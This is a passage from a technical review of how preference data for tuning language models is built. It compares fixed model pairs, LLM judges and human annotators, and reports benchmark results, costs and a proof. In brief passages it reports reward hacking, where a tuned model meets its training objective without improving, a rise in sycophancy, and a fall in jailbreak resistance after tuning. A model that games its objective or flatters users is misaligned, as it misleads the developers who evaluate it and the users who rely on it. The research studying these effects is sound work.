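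The model tuned on these pairs averaged 63.4, and the official Tülu 3 model at the same stage averaged 63.0. The fixed pair matched the judged data but did not clearly beat it. The researchers picked the best of five random seeds, and the Tülu 3 team also chose among seeds. Such choices can easily move an average by a few tenths of a point. The whole lead also comes from AlpacaEval 2, the only one of the 11 benchmarks that an LLM judge scores, and both models average 66.1 on the other ten.

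Matching the judged data was much cheaper. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, and generating their own answers took about 6 per cent of the original computation. The result also held for a second starting model. OLMo-2-7B, an open model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own judged preference data.

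The weaker pairs also worked, though less well. The Tülu model reached 61.1 when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the chosen responses and Llama-3.2-1B wrote the rejected ones. It reached 59.3 with Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses chosen over Qwen2.5-0.5B's, even though Qwen2.5-1.5B itself averaged 45.8, more than 11 points below the model being trained.

To find out what the size rule loses by ignoring the answers, the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the best set of pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5 per cent of them. The model tuned on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule, so the judge did not improve the average in this test. But it had only two answers to choose from, both from small models, whereas a judge in an ordinary pipeline can pick the best answer from several strong models.

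They also measured how large the quality gap has to be. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o's ratings to measure each model's average quality. The tuned model's score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the model being tuned, improved the score less than their gap predicted. Once the model generating the chosen answers was about as good as the one being tuned, using a better one made little further difference.

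The model got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter writer's answers over those of either the 32-billion or the 14-billion one. During training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely, which is the displacement that Razin and colleagues described. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when the rejected answer is much better than what the model can write, because training then pushes the model away from good behaviour.

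Size is also a poor guide to some kinds of quality. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 57.6 and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 71.1. The rule still labelled every answer from the 3B model as better. After tuning on those pairs, the Tülu model's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after tuning on the judged data. A developer who uses a fixed model pair has to check that the larger model is better at everything the prompts cover.

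### Why two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their claim for logistic regression, a far simpler setting than a language model. The student and its two teachers are yes-or-no classifiers, each represented by a vector in $d$ dimensions. A classifier answers "yes" to inputs within 90 degrees of its vector. A perfect classifier $\theta^*$ defines the right answers. When inputs are drawn evenly from all directions, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. The cosines of these angles are $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse teacher. A higher cosine means higher accuracy.

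The argument then runs as follows.

1. For each input, the better teacher's answer is the chosen label and the worse teacher's answer the rejected one. If the teachers agree, the two labels cancel and the student does not change.
2. If they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's answer. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student's arrow in the direction $u_c - u_r$, the difference between the two teachers' arrows after scaling both to length one.
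3. The part of this step that points along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the better teacher really is better, even if the student already outperforms both.
4. The rest of the step points sideways and comes from mistakes that the two teachers do not share. It does harm if it lines up with the student's own mistakes.

The student therefore improves at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0,$$

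where $s$ measures the overlap between the student's mistakes and the sideways part of the step. In a space of many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to zero and the first term wins. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90 per cent of randomly drawn teacher pairs to help.

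The theorem explains why the student can improve, but in this example, if the errors are exactly perpendicular, stopping at the best point only raises the student from 80 to about 80.2 per cent. Training far beyond that point lowers it towards 57 per cent, because the sideways part of the step keeps accumulating. So the proof gives a reason to stop training early, but it does not account for gains of six points on language benchmarks.

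It also shows where the method is vulnerable. Mistakes that both teachers make cancel, which is an argument for choosing teachers from the same family, but mistakes that only one makes push the student in the same direction at every step, and more data does not average them out. The theorem treats those mistakes as random directions that rarely matter to the student, but two real language models differ systematically, for example in answer length and formatting.

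### When every writer in the pool is good

A pipeline with a judge also needs a quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, and it can lose that gap as models improve. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports an attempt to modernise the pipeline behind the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 preference data. The team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and used a newer pool of models to write the answers. The new data gave no gain over the OLMo 2 data and hurt performance on several benchmarks. The team suspected that most of the models in the pool had become so capable that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed.

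They made two repairs. They included some answers from weaker models in every set, and they always used the lowest-rated answer as the rejected one. Separately, they built pairs in which the chosen answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, and finally they combined both kinds of data. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on nine benchmarks, and the averages without AlpacaEval 2.

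| Preference data | Average of nine | Without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 | 55.4 |
| Old OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 58.1 |
| New judge and new pool | 55.4 | 56.4 |
| The same, with weak writers added | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| Fixed model pair only | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| Fixed model pair and repaired judged data | 60.4 | 61.7 |

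The second column shows why the team considered the update a failure even though the overall average hardly moved. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 35.2 to 47.5, which hid a loss of 1.7 points on the other eight benchmarks. The repairs recovered that loss and added a little more. Both repairs widened the gap and raised the average, which supports the team's explanation, but the team does not report the size of the gap at each stage.

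Combining the two kinds of data worked best by a clear margin, and the team concludes that models learn different things from each. About two-thirds of the combination's lead over the fixed pair comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The combined data scored 66.9 there, against 49.5 for the fixed pair and 53.6 for the judged data.

The leap-year example shows why the team needed both repairs. Its expected gap is 1.33 points if the pipeline picks the rejected answer at random from the lower three, and 2.25 if it always picks the worst.

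Now suppose that four strong models answer the same question and score 4.75, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.25. If the rejected answer is drawn at random from the lower three, the expected gap falls to 0.33. Always rejecting the worst answer raises it only to 0.5, because all four answers are close in quality. If a weak model replaces the fourth model and scores 2.5, a random draw picks its answer only one time in three, and the expected gap is 0.92. The gap returns to 2.25 on every such prompt only if the pool includes the weak model and the worst answer is always rejected.

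The Olmo team also used a fixed model pair for their reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Few such open models existed, so the team could not assemble a varied pool. They first tried supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers, which lowered their model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO, with the same answers as the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9. This repeats the pattern of the UltraFeedback-Weak pilot in a different setting, since Qwen3-32B scored well above the model being trained. It is not fully independent confirmation, because the two projects share at least one author.

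### Style as a shortcut to the label

When one model always writes the preferred answers and another always writes the rejected ones, the model being tuned can reduce its loss by learning to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) expressed this objection as a formula and tested it in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

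Take any habit that an answer either shows or does not, such as the use of bullet points. Suppose a classifier sees only whether each of two answers has bullet points, and has to guess which answer is the chosen one. It picks the answer with bullet points, and tosses a coin if both have them or neither does. Its accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = P(\text{only the chosen answer has them}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{both or neither}).$$

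The three possible cases, "only chosen", "only rejected" and "both or neither", add up to one. Substituting for the last of them gives

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{only chosen}) - P(\text{only rejected})\big].$$

Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen answers with bullet points and $p_r$ the share of rejected answers with them. Pairs in which both answers have them count equally towards $p_c$ and $p_r$, so the bracket equals $p_c - p_r$. If the habit is more common among rejected answers, the classifier can bet the other way, which gives

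$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose the larger model, whose answer is always the chosen one, uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent. If they write independently, only the chosen answer has bullet points in 56 per cent of pairs, and both or neither have them in another 38 per cent. A classifier that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, is right in 56 + 19 = 75 per cent of pairs. By the same calculation, if the larger model is correct 80 per cent of the time and the smaller one 60 per cent, correctness predicts the label in only 60 per cent of pairs. Using bullet points is therefore easier to learn from such a dataset than being correct.

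Collecting more pairs does not help, because each new pair comes from the same two models. An even balance over the whole dataset can also hide differences within subjects. Suppose the larger model uses a marker in 90 per cent of its maths answers and 10 per cent of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and coding prompts, the overall rates are identical and the formula gives 50 per cent. Within each subject it gives 90 per cent, and a language model can easily distinguish maths questions from coding ones.

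The formula also applies to judged data, but with a pool, one model writes the chosen answer for some prompts and the rejected answer for others, so its habits appear on both sides and $p_c$ and $p_r$ stay closer together. Cui and colleagues had a similar concern when they put several sizes of the same model into UltraFeedback's pool. Curci and colleagues prove that the difference between $p_c$ and $p_r$ disappears if the judge attends only to real quality and the habit is unrelated to quality. Real judges don't meet the first condition, and the second fails whenever better models also write longer answers, as the researchers acknowledge, so a pool reduces the problem without eliminating it.

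### The regenerated OLMo 2 data

To test the argument, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from the judged preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B and regenerated the completions five times, each time with a different fixed pair of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Gemma 2 family. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The five fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best pair raised it by only 0.67. The difference was largest on IFEval, where the original data raised the score by 7.79 points and the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.31.

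During training, the models were about 27 percentage points better at telling chosen from rejected answers with fixed pairs, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the training objective without getting better at the task. This interpretation assumes that the real quality gap was the same in both kinds of data. A 32-billion-parameter model's answers may also be easier to tell from a 0.6-billion-parameter model's because they are much better.

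Length was one obvious shortcut. In the original data, the chosen answer was longer in 55 per cent of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, those figures rose to 82 per cent and 510 characters. With the Gemma pair, they were 87 per cent and 723 characters. The two OLMo pairs did not favour longer answers, as the chosen one was longer in only 48 and 44 per cent of cases. They still lowered the OLMo model's average by 0.88 and 0.44 points, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

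The researchers therefore looked at formatting in answers to GSM8K problems. They recorded 11 features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around the final answer, and trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers using only these features. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The classifier reached 83 per cent for one of the OLMo pairs and 100 per cent for another pair, which the team picked as an extreme case. These figures cover only maths answers, and there are no matching figures for the judged data, so we can tell that a shortcut existed but not how much worse it was than usual. Fixed pairs may also pass on habits other than formatting, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) links them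 to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

If the trouble comes from having only two models write the answers, using more models should reduce it even without a judge. Curci and colleagues first tried this by mixing seven of the models from their earlier pairs, with the larger ones always writing the chosen answer. They then sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a coding benchmark, and drew each pair from two different tiers. The table shows the change in average score on seven benchmarks.

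| Model in training | Original judged data | Five fixed pairs, average | Seven writers | Nine writers in tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The nine-writer mix did better than the average fixed pair for three of the four models, but it recovered well under half of the distance to the judged data. The seven-writer mix made less difference. In that mix, each writer still produced only chosen or only rejected answers, so its habits still predicted the label. In the nine-writer mix, the three middle-tier writers produced both kinds. The formula predicts that this mix would do better, because a writer's habits can cancel only if it produces both chosen and rejected answers.

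The better instruction-following in the nine-writer result may have come from choosing writers that were good at it, rather than from using more writers. Most of the improvement was on IFEval, and the models that wrote the chosen answers were selected partly on their IFEval scores. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.1 points on IFEval and lost 3.1 on GSM8K.

### What could reconcile the results

Which models wrote the completions does not explain why fixed pairs worked for one model and failed for another. Pairing chosen completions from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model by 5.7 points, but the same pairing was one of the five that did little for OLMo 2 1B.

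Model size is a more natural explanation, but probably not a sufficient one. The successes came from models with at least 7 billion parameters, but Curci and colleagues also tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and all three did worse than with the original data. Two of them ended below their starting point. These were finished chat models that gained only 0.5 to 1.8 points even from the judged data, so they may have had little left to learn from the prompts. The successful runs started from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. However, OLMo 2 1B also started from that stage, and fixed pairs did not help it.

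The amount of training may matter more. Geng and colleagues tried several dataset sizes, usually got slightly better results from part of the data than from all of it, and used learning rates as low as $5 \times 10^{-8}$. In the *Olmo 3* experiments with fixed pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic-puzzle benchmark stopped rising at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Curci and colleagues always trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, or 128,000 pairs in total. In their first experiments, which include the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the lowest learning rate was $10^{-7}$. They later found that fixed-pair data needed lower rates and extended the search, so the early comparisons probably understate how well fixed pairs work. The need for low learning rates also fits their own account and the logistic-regression proof, in which a model that trains too long picks up its teachers' quirks.

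Filtering seems less important. The Olmo team removed chosen answers in which a model revealed its identity, and limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers for chat prompts. Geng and colleagues got their result without such filters. Their chosen answers were shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 709 tokens against 777, possibly because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Their pairs therefore had no bias towards long answers, but the OLMo pairs also lacked that bias and still failed.

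Mixing fixed pairs with judged pairs has the best support, particularly for instruction-following. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the fixed pairs alone lowered IFEval from 83.2 to 78.6 but raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.5 to 79.1. Adding the judged pairs brought IFEval back to 83.0 and kept MATH at 80.0. The two models that Geng and colleagues tuned also scored higher on IFEval with judged data, by 1.8 and 0.8 points. A larger model may beat a smaller one more reliably on maths problems than on instructions such as a word limit, where a judge that reads the answers can help. Mixing also makes shortcuts such as formatting less predictive of the label. If bullet points predict the label 75 per cent of the time in one half of the data and 50 per cent in the other, they predict it 62.5 per cent of the time overall.

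Mixing cannot explain why fixed pairs succeeded on their own for the Tülu model and for OLMo-2-7B. The closest comparison is between OLMo-2-7B, which gained five points when trained to prefer Qwen2.5-3B's responses over Qwen2.5-1.5B's, and OLMo 2 1B, which gained almost nothing from five other model pairs. Neither team tuned the smaller model on the Qwen2.5 data, a test that would show whether the model or the data made the difference.

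## The case for keeping people in the labelling

A developer can label data with an LLM judge or a fixed model pair without asking anyone which answer they prefer. Supporters of human labelling object that developers collect preference data to learn what people want, and that a judge can only estimate this. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also warns of a feedback loop in which models trained on machine labels increasingly reflect the labelling model's biases.

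A judge model's preferences can also affect the benchmarks used to test reward models. In RewardBench, people labelled the correct answers to some of the harder chat questions, and GPT-4 labelled the others. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares its own reward model, trained on human labels, with a leading competitor whose training data apparently included GPT-4's verdicts. Its model trailed by at most 2.2 points on the questions labelled by people, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that the competitor had learned to predict GPT-4's verdicts, though the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways.

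There is also a legal reason to use people. According to Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who made HelpSteer2, several providers forbid customers to use model output to develop competing models. That makes GPT-4-labelled datasets such as UltraFeedback risky for a company that trains its own models. The HelpSteer2 team therefore took only the users' messages from ShareGPT and had an in-house model write the assistant's replies. Its larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used 17 models that allow commercial use, two of them under a contract with the French developer Mistral. But a developer can also avoid the restriction by choosing a judge model with a permissive licence, so this argument supports using open models as much as using people.

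The leading laboratories still pay for human judgement. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring specialists to annotate data in 2025, even though they had access to the strongest models. The job advertisements don't show how much of that work was preference labelling.

### From HelpSteer2 to HelpSteer3-Preference

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the data company Scale AI. Each annotator rated two answers to the same prompt, one after the other, scoring each from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Rating the two in sequence helps keep the scores comparable and makes careless work easier to spot. Three people rated every answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

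The vendor had at least two people review each annotation and removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with the rest. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped a prompt if those still differed by more than two points. The vendor and the team together threw away about half of what they had collected.

The same annotators also compared the two answers directly, and NVIDIA later released these comparisons as HelpSteer2-Preference. The scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It has no option for a tie because the team wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. Direct comparison picks up preferences that ratings miss. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases.

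HelpSteer2 keeps the three closest annotator votes on each pair and rounds their mean. If four annotators give a pair −2, 1, 2 and 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 2 rounds to 2, so the second answer wins and the dissenting vote is discarded. If the votes are −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three still span four points, so HelpSteer2 drops the pair. It also drops pairs whose mean rounds to zero. After this filtering, 7,118 of the 10,681 pairs remained.

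These filters explain the high agreement rates in the HelpSteer papers. The teams measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. It was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, which is only moderate. Removing outlying votes and wide disagreements raised it to 0.843, and also removing near-ties raised it to 0.878. The raw figure is the better guide to how far people agree, because the votes behind the final figure were selected for agreeing with each other.

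HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs, and again three to five people compared each one. The HelpSteer2 team had removed non-English prompts and programming questions because its annotators could not judge them. The new project recruited specialists instead.

| Subset | Pairs | Extra requirement for annotators | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | 0.896 |
| Science and maths | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
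| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual (13 languages) | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could use a search engine to check facts but were not allowed to use a language model. Each wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words for every choice.

Written reasons let others check a label, but they have not yet proved useful for training. Wang and colleagues used the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference to train a model that explains its choice before giving it, and this model scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the better answer, and their best reward model, which gives a numerical score, reached 94.1.

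### What the human labels achieve

Most of the evidence for these datasets concerns reward models rather than DPO. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above a subtly wrong one, even when the wrong one is longer or better formatted. JudgeBench uses hard questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The best scores with HelpSteer3 data were 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench, compared with 77.3 and 68.6 for HelpSteer2-Preference.

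Those figures make the gain look larger than it is. The two best scores come from different models, one trained only on the multilingual pairs and the other only on the English pairs. A model trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference scored 78.5 and 68.9, barely ahead of one trained on a dataset less than a quarter as large.

A comparison from outside NVIDIA is less favourable to human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets, then tested each model on seven benchmarks. One benchmark measures how well a reward model predicts people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

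| Training data | Main source of labels | Average of seven | Predicting Arena votes | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B preference mix | LLM judge | 69.4 | 63.1 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | LLM judge | 68.8 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B preference mix | LLM judge | 68.7 | 63.9 | 71.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | 68.2 | 65.5 | 70.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | 63.6 | 61.5 | 66.3 |
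| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | Website visitors | 61.7 | 69.4 | 58.4 |

Human labels did not produce the best reward model overall, but HelpSteer3 came within half a point of the Tülu 3 mix with about a seventh as many pairs. The reward model trained on Arena votes was the best at predicting other Arena votes but did badly on RM-Bench, where style can mislead a reward model. Arena voters seem to reward presentation, and a model trained on their votes learns to do the same. This is an error only if the developer wants to predict what people would choose after checking the facts, rather than what they do choose.

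The HelpSteer2-Preference project includes one of the few direct tests of human labels with DPO, in which the team tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on human-labelled pairs. The team also used its best reward model to train the same Llama with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
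| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| REINFORCE with the reward model | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

DPO produced a small gain on one benchmark and none on the other, which may be due to the completions rather than the labels. Older NVIDIA models had written most of the completions, and many were probably worse than what Llama-3.1-70B could already write. REINFORCE avoided this problem because the model wrote new answers during training and the reward model scored them. The human labels were much more useful once the model was no longer trained on the original completions. However, an LLM judge scored both benchmarks, and the REINFORCE model wrote the longest answers.

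### A human-checked core for machine labels

Liu and colleagues tried to extend human judgement to far more data than people could label. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They first tried to write new answers as well, but could not afford it at that scale, so the project relabels old pairs instead of regenerating them. Its first stage is a loop:

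1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is, what the user wants from an answer and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Annotators check some of the pairs against these descriptions. They can search the web, have code run and consult language models, but the final decision has to be their own. These are the "gold" pairs.
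3. The team trains a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tests it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, a program searches the unlabelled data for similar pairs. If the reward model gets the gold pair wrong, the program retrieves eight. If the model gives the right answer a probability $p$ above one half, the program retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A hesitant 0.6 brings in four new pairs and a confident 0.95 only one.
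5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs and combine their votes. Their prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with the human decisions, to serve as examples.

The team went through the loop eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. No people took part in the second stage. The team checked the existing labels against two reward models, the best one from the loop and one trained only on human-checked pairs, and used language models to examine pairs where the best model's preference differed from the label. About 26 million pairs passed. The team also took pairs from the 14 million it had discarded and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Adding these raised the average score of its 8-billion-parameter reward model on the seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, so many labels in public datasets were probably the wrong way round. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion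 parameters, had scored 73.8.

In an early version of the project, about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model, while adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement.

The team ran several versions of the first round to measure how much people contributed. The reward model's average rose by only 0.1 points when language models checked the added pairs without human examples, compared with 2.3 points when people checked them. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the gain from language models alone. This was still less than human checking achieved, but it is cheap to apply to millions of pairs.

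A separate experiment varied what the annotators could use. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding the machine-written descriptions increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models increased it to 3.2. Each version used a different set of pairs, and the sets could differ by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain does not clearly show that unaided people did better than language models. Most of the benefit came from people who had good instructions and could check facts.

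Language models wrote the criteria and helped with the checking, so the "human" core is partly machine-made. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed criteria may suppress minority preferences, and annotators discarded pairs they could not decide on. The judges in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Current judges might do better without human help, and the team says it could not afford to test the strongest reasoning models of the time at scale.

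### Sending only the hard cases to people

If a judge labels most pairs correctly, people can spend their time on the rest. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a way to find the mislabelled pairs when a company wants to adapt a model to its own needs. A language model labels the whole dataset, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores over its training data shows which groups of pairs the language model has probably mislabelled. People correct these, and the process repeats. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of full human annotation with a small fraction of the human work.

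Using a reward model to choose which labels people check should work better for scattered mistakes than for a consistent bias. A reward model learns the general pattern in its labels, so an occasional wrong label stands out. If the judge always favours long answers, the reward model learns that too, and the biased labels look normal. People would also have to check a random sample to find such a bias.

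People can also label a few hundred pairs and have a program extend their labels to the rest. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. It compares the probe's labels with 50,000 original labels from HH-RLHF, an early human-labelled dataset from Anthropic. That is a hundred times as many human labels as the probe needed. Four people compared answers from the tuned models on 250 pairs. With DPO, the probe's labels clearly beat random ones but did worse than the full human set. With IPO, a related tuning method, they beat both. DPO was the most sensitive to wrong labels of the methods in the study, which is a reason to be careful about replacing human labels when using it.

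### Preferences from real conversations

Shi and colleagues looked for signs of what users themselves wanted, rather than relying on paid annotators, who judge answers to other people's questions. They had GPT-4o search 148,715 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction with an answer, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. About 12.8 per cent contained at least one. GPT-4o agreed with human experts fairly well on satisfaction (kappa 0.69) and less well on dissatisfaction (0.50).

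GPT-4o then summarised what the user seemed to want, for example a shorter and more direct answer. In one version of the dataset, the answer that had annoyed the user became the rejected one, and GPT-4o wrote the chosen one with the summary as an instruction. This produced 20,281 pairs. In the on-policy version, the model to be tuned wrote both answers but saw the summary only when it wrote the chosen one.

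The researchers compared this data with regenerated UltraFeedback data, in which GPT-4o had picked the preferred answers. They trained three small models on each dataset, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then with DPO. The table gives the models' scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Phi 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | 34.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
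| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | 32.5 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| WildFeedback, on-policy | 29.0 | 30.1 | 42.6 |
| UltraFeedback, on-policy | 27.2 | 28.8 | 38.3 |

WildFeedback did better in five of the six comparisons, and on Arena-Hard in all six, though often by less than two points. User feedback may not be the reason, because the prompts also differ. WildFeedback's are real conversations averaging 929 tokens, while UltraFeedback's average 159. In the GPT-4o version, one model also writes every chosen answer, and every rejected answer comes from the original ChatGPT conversation, so the tuned model could learn to recognise the author, as with a fixed model pair.

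No user saw the new answers. When GPT-4o checked a sample against the summaries of users' wishes, it preferred its own chosen answer in a little over 70 per cent of cases. For the smaller models the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers removed the smaller models' pairs that failed the check but kept all of GPT-4o's, so a sizeable minority of GPT-4o's pairs may not reflect what the user asked for.

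Complaints are also an unrepresentative sample. Conversations with a sign of dissatisfaction outnumbered those with a sign of satisfaction by 2.5 to 1, and most users gave no reaction. Some users wanted things that a developer would not want to teach a model, such as explicit content. The team added an instruction to keep the chosen answers safe, but says this is not foolproof.

### Disagreement, taste and cost

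Critics of human labelling argue that people disagree too much to serve as a standard. Three projects measured how often people agree with each other and how often a language model agrees with them. The tasks differ, so the percentages can be compared within a row but not across rows.

| Task | People with people | Language model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from UltraFeedback and similar sets (Cui and colleagues) | 56 | 60 |
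| Answers checked against users' wishes (Shi and colleagues) | 63 | 57 |
| Objective choices (Liu and colleagues) | 81 | 75 |
| Subjective choices (Liu and colleagues) | 76 | 63 |

In the rows from Liu and colleagues, accuracy is measured against gold labels, and the people worked without language models. Both did worse on subjective choices than on objective ones, but the language models lost 12 points and the people only 5. This supports the idea that language-model judges are weaker on taste than on fact, though the evidence is not neutral because people made the gold labels. On objective choices, language models with human guidance and examples reached 93 per cent, well above people working alone, and the team came to trust language models more than its annotators on maths and code.

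Some disagreement between annotators is also informative. When Zhang and colleagues counted conflicting votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they left out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The HelpSteer teams filter out many such conflicts to get cleaner labels. The remaining labels record preferences that most annotators share, so a developer who wants to serve people with different tastes has less reason to ask them.

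How much annotators favour long answers seems to depend on who they are and what instructions they get. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating was only 0.08, down from 0.20 in the first HelpSteer. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the effect differed sharply between groups of annotators. A reward model trained on the English pairs chose a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6 per cent of the time, but only 59.8 per cent of the time when the wrong answer was long. For the model trained on the multilingual pairs, the figure fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent. The multilingual annotators came from a different company, but the prompts differed too. HelpSteer2's five ratings do not cover tone, so they cannot show whether annotators reward an answer for sounding confident.

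The instructions given to human labellers can matter as much as their taste. NVIDIA asked its programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8 per cent on JudgeBench's coding questions, which test only correctness and on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

Human labelling is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Over nine months, that is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a per cent of the final 26 million. Each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, even though some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. In a budgeting example, the team assumes $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for a machine label with human examples, so $25,000 buys 50,000 human labels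 or 500,000 machine labels.

People have to label the new answers each time a dataset is regenerated, so the cost recurs. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, came from models that were popular in August 2024. A reward model trained on the human labels can score newer answers at little cost, but it may become less reliable as those answers differ more from the ones people judged.

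## Does regenerated data train better models than the original data?

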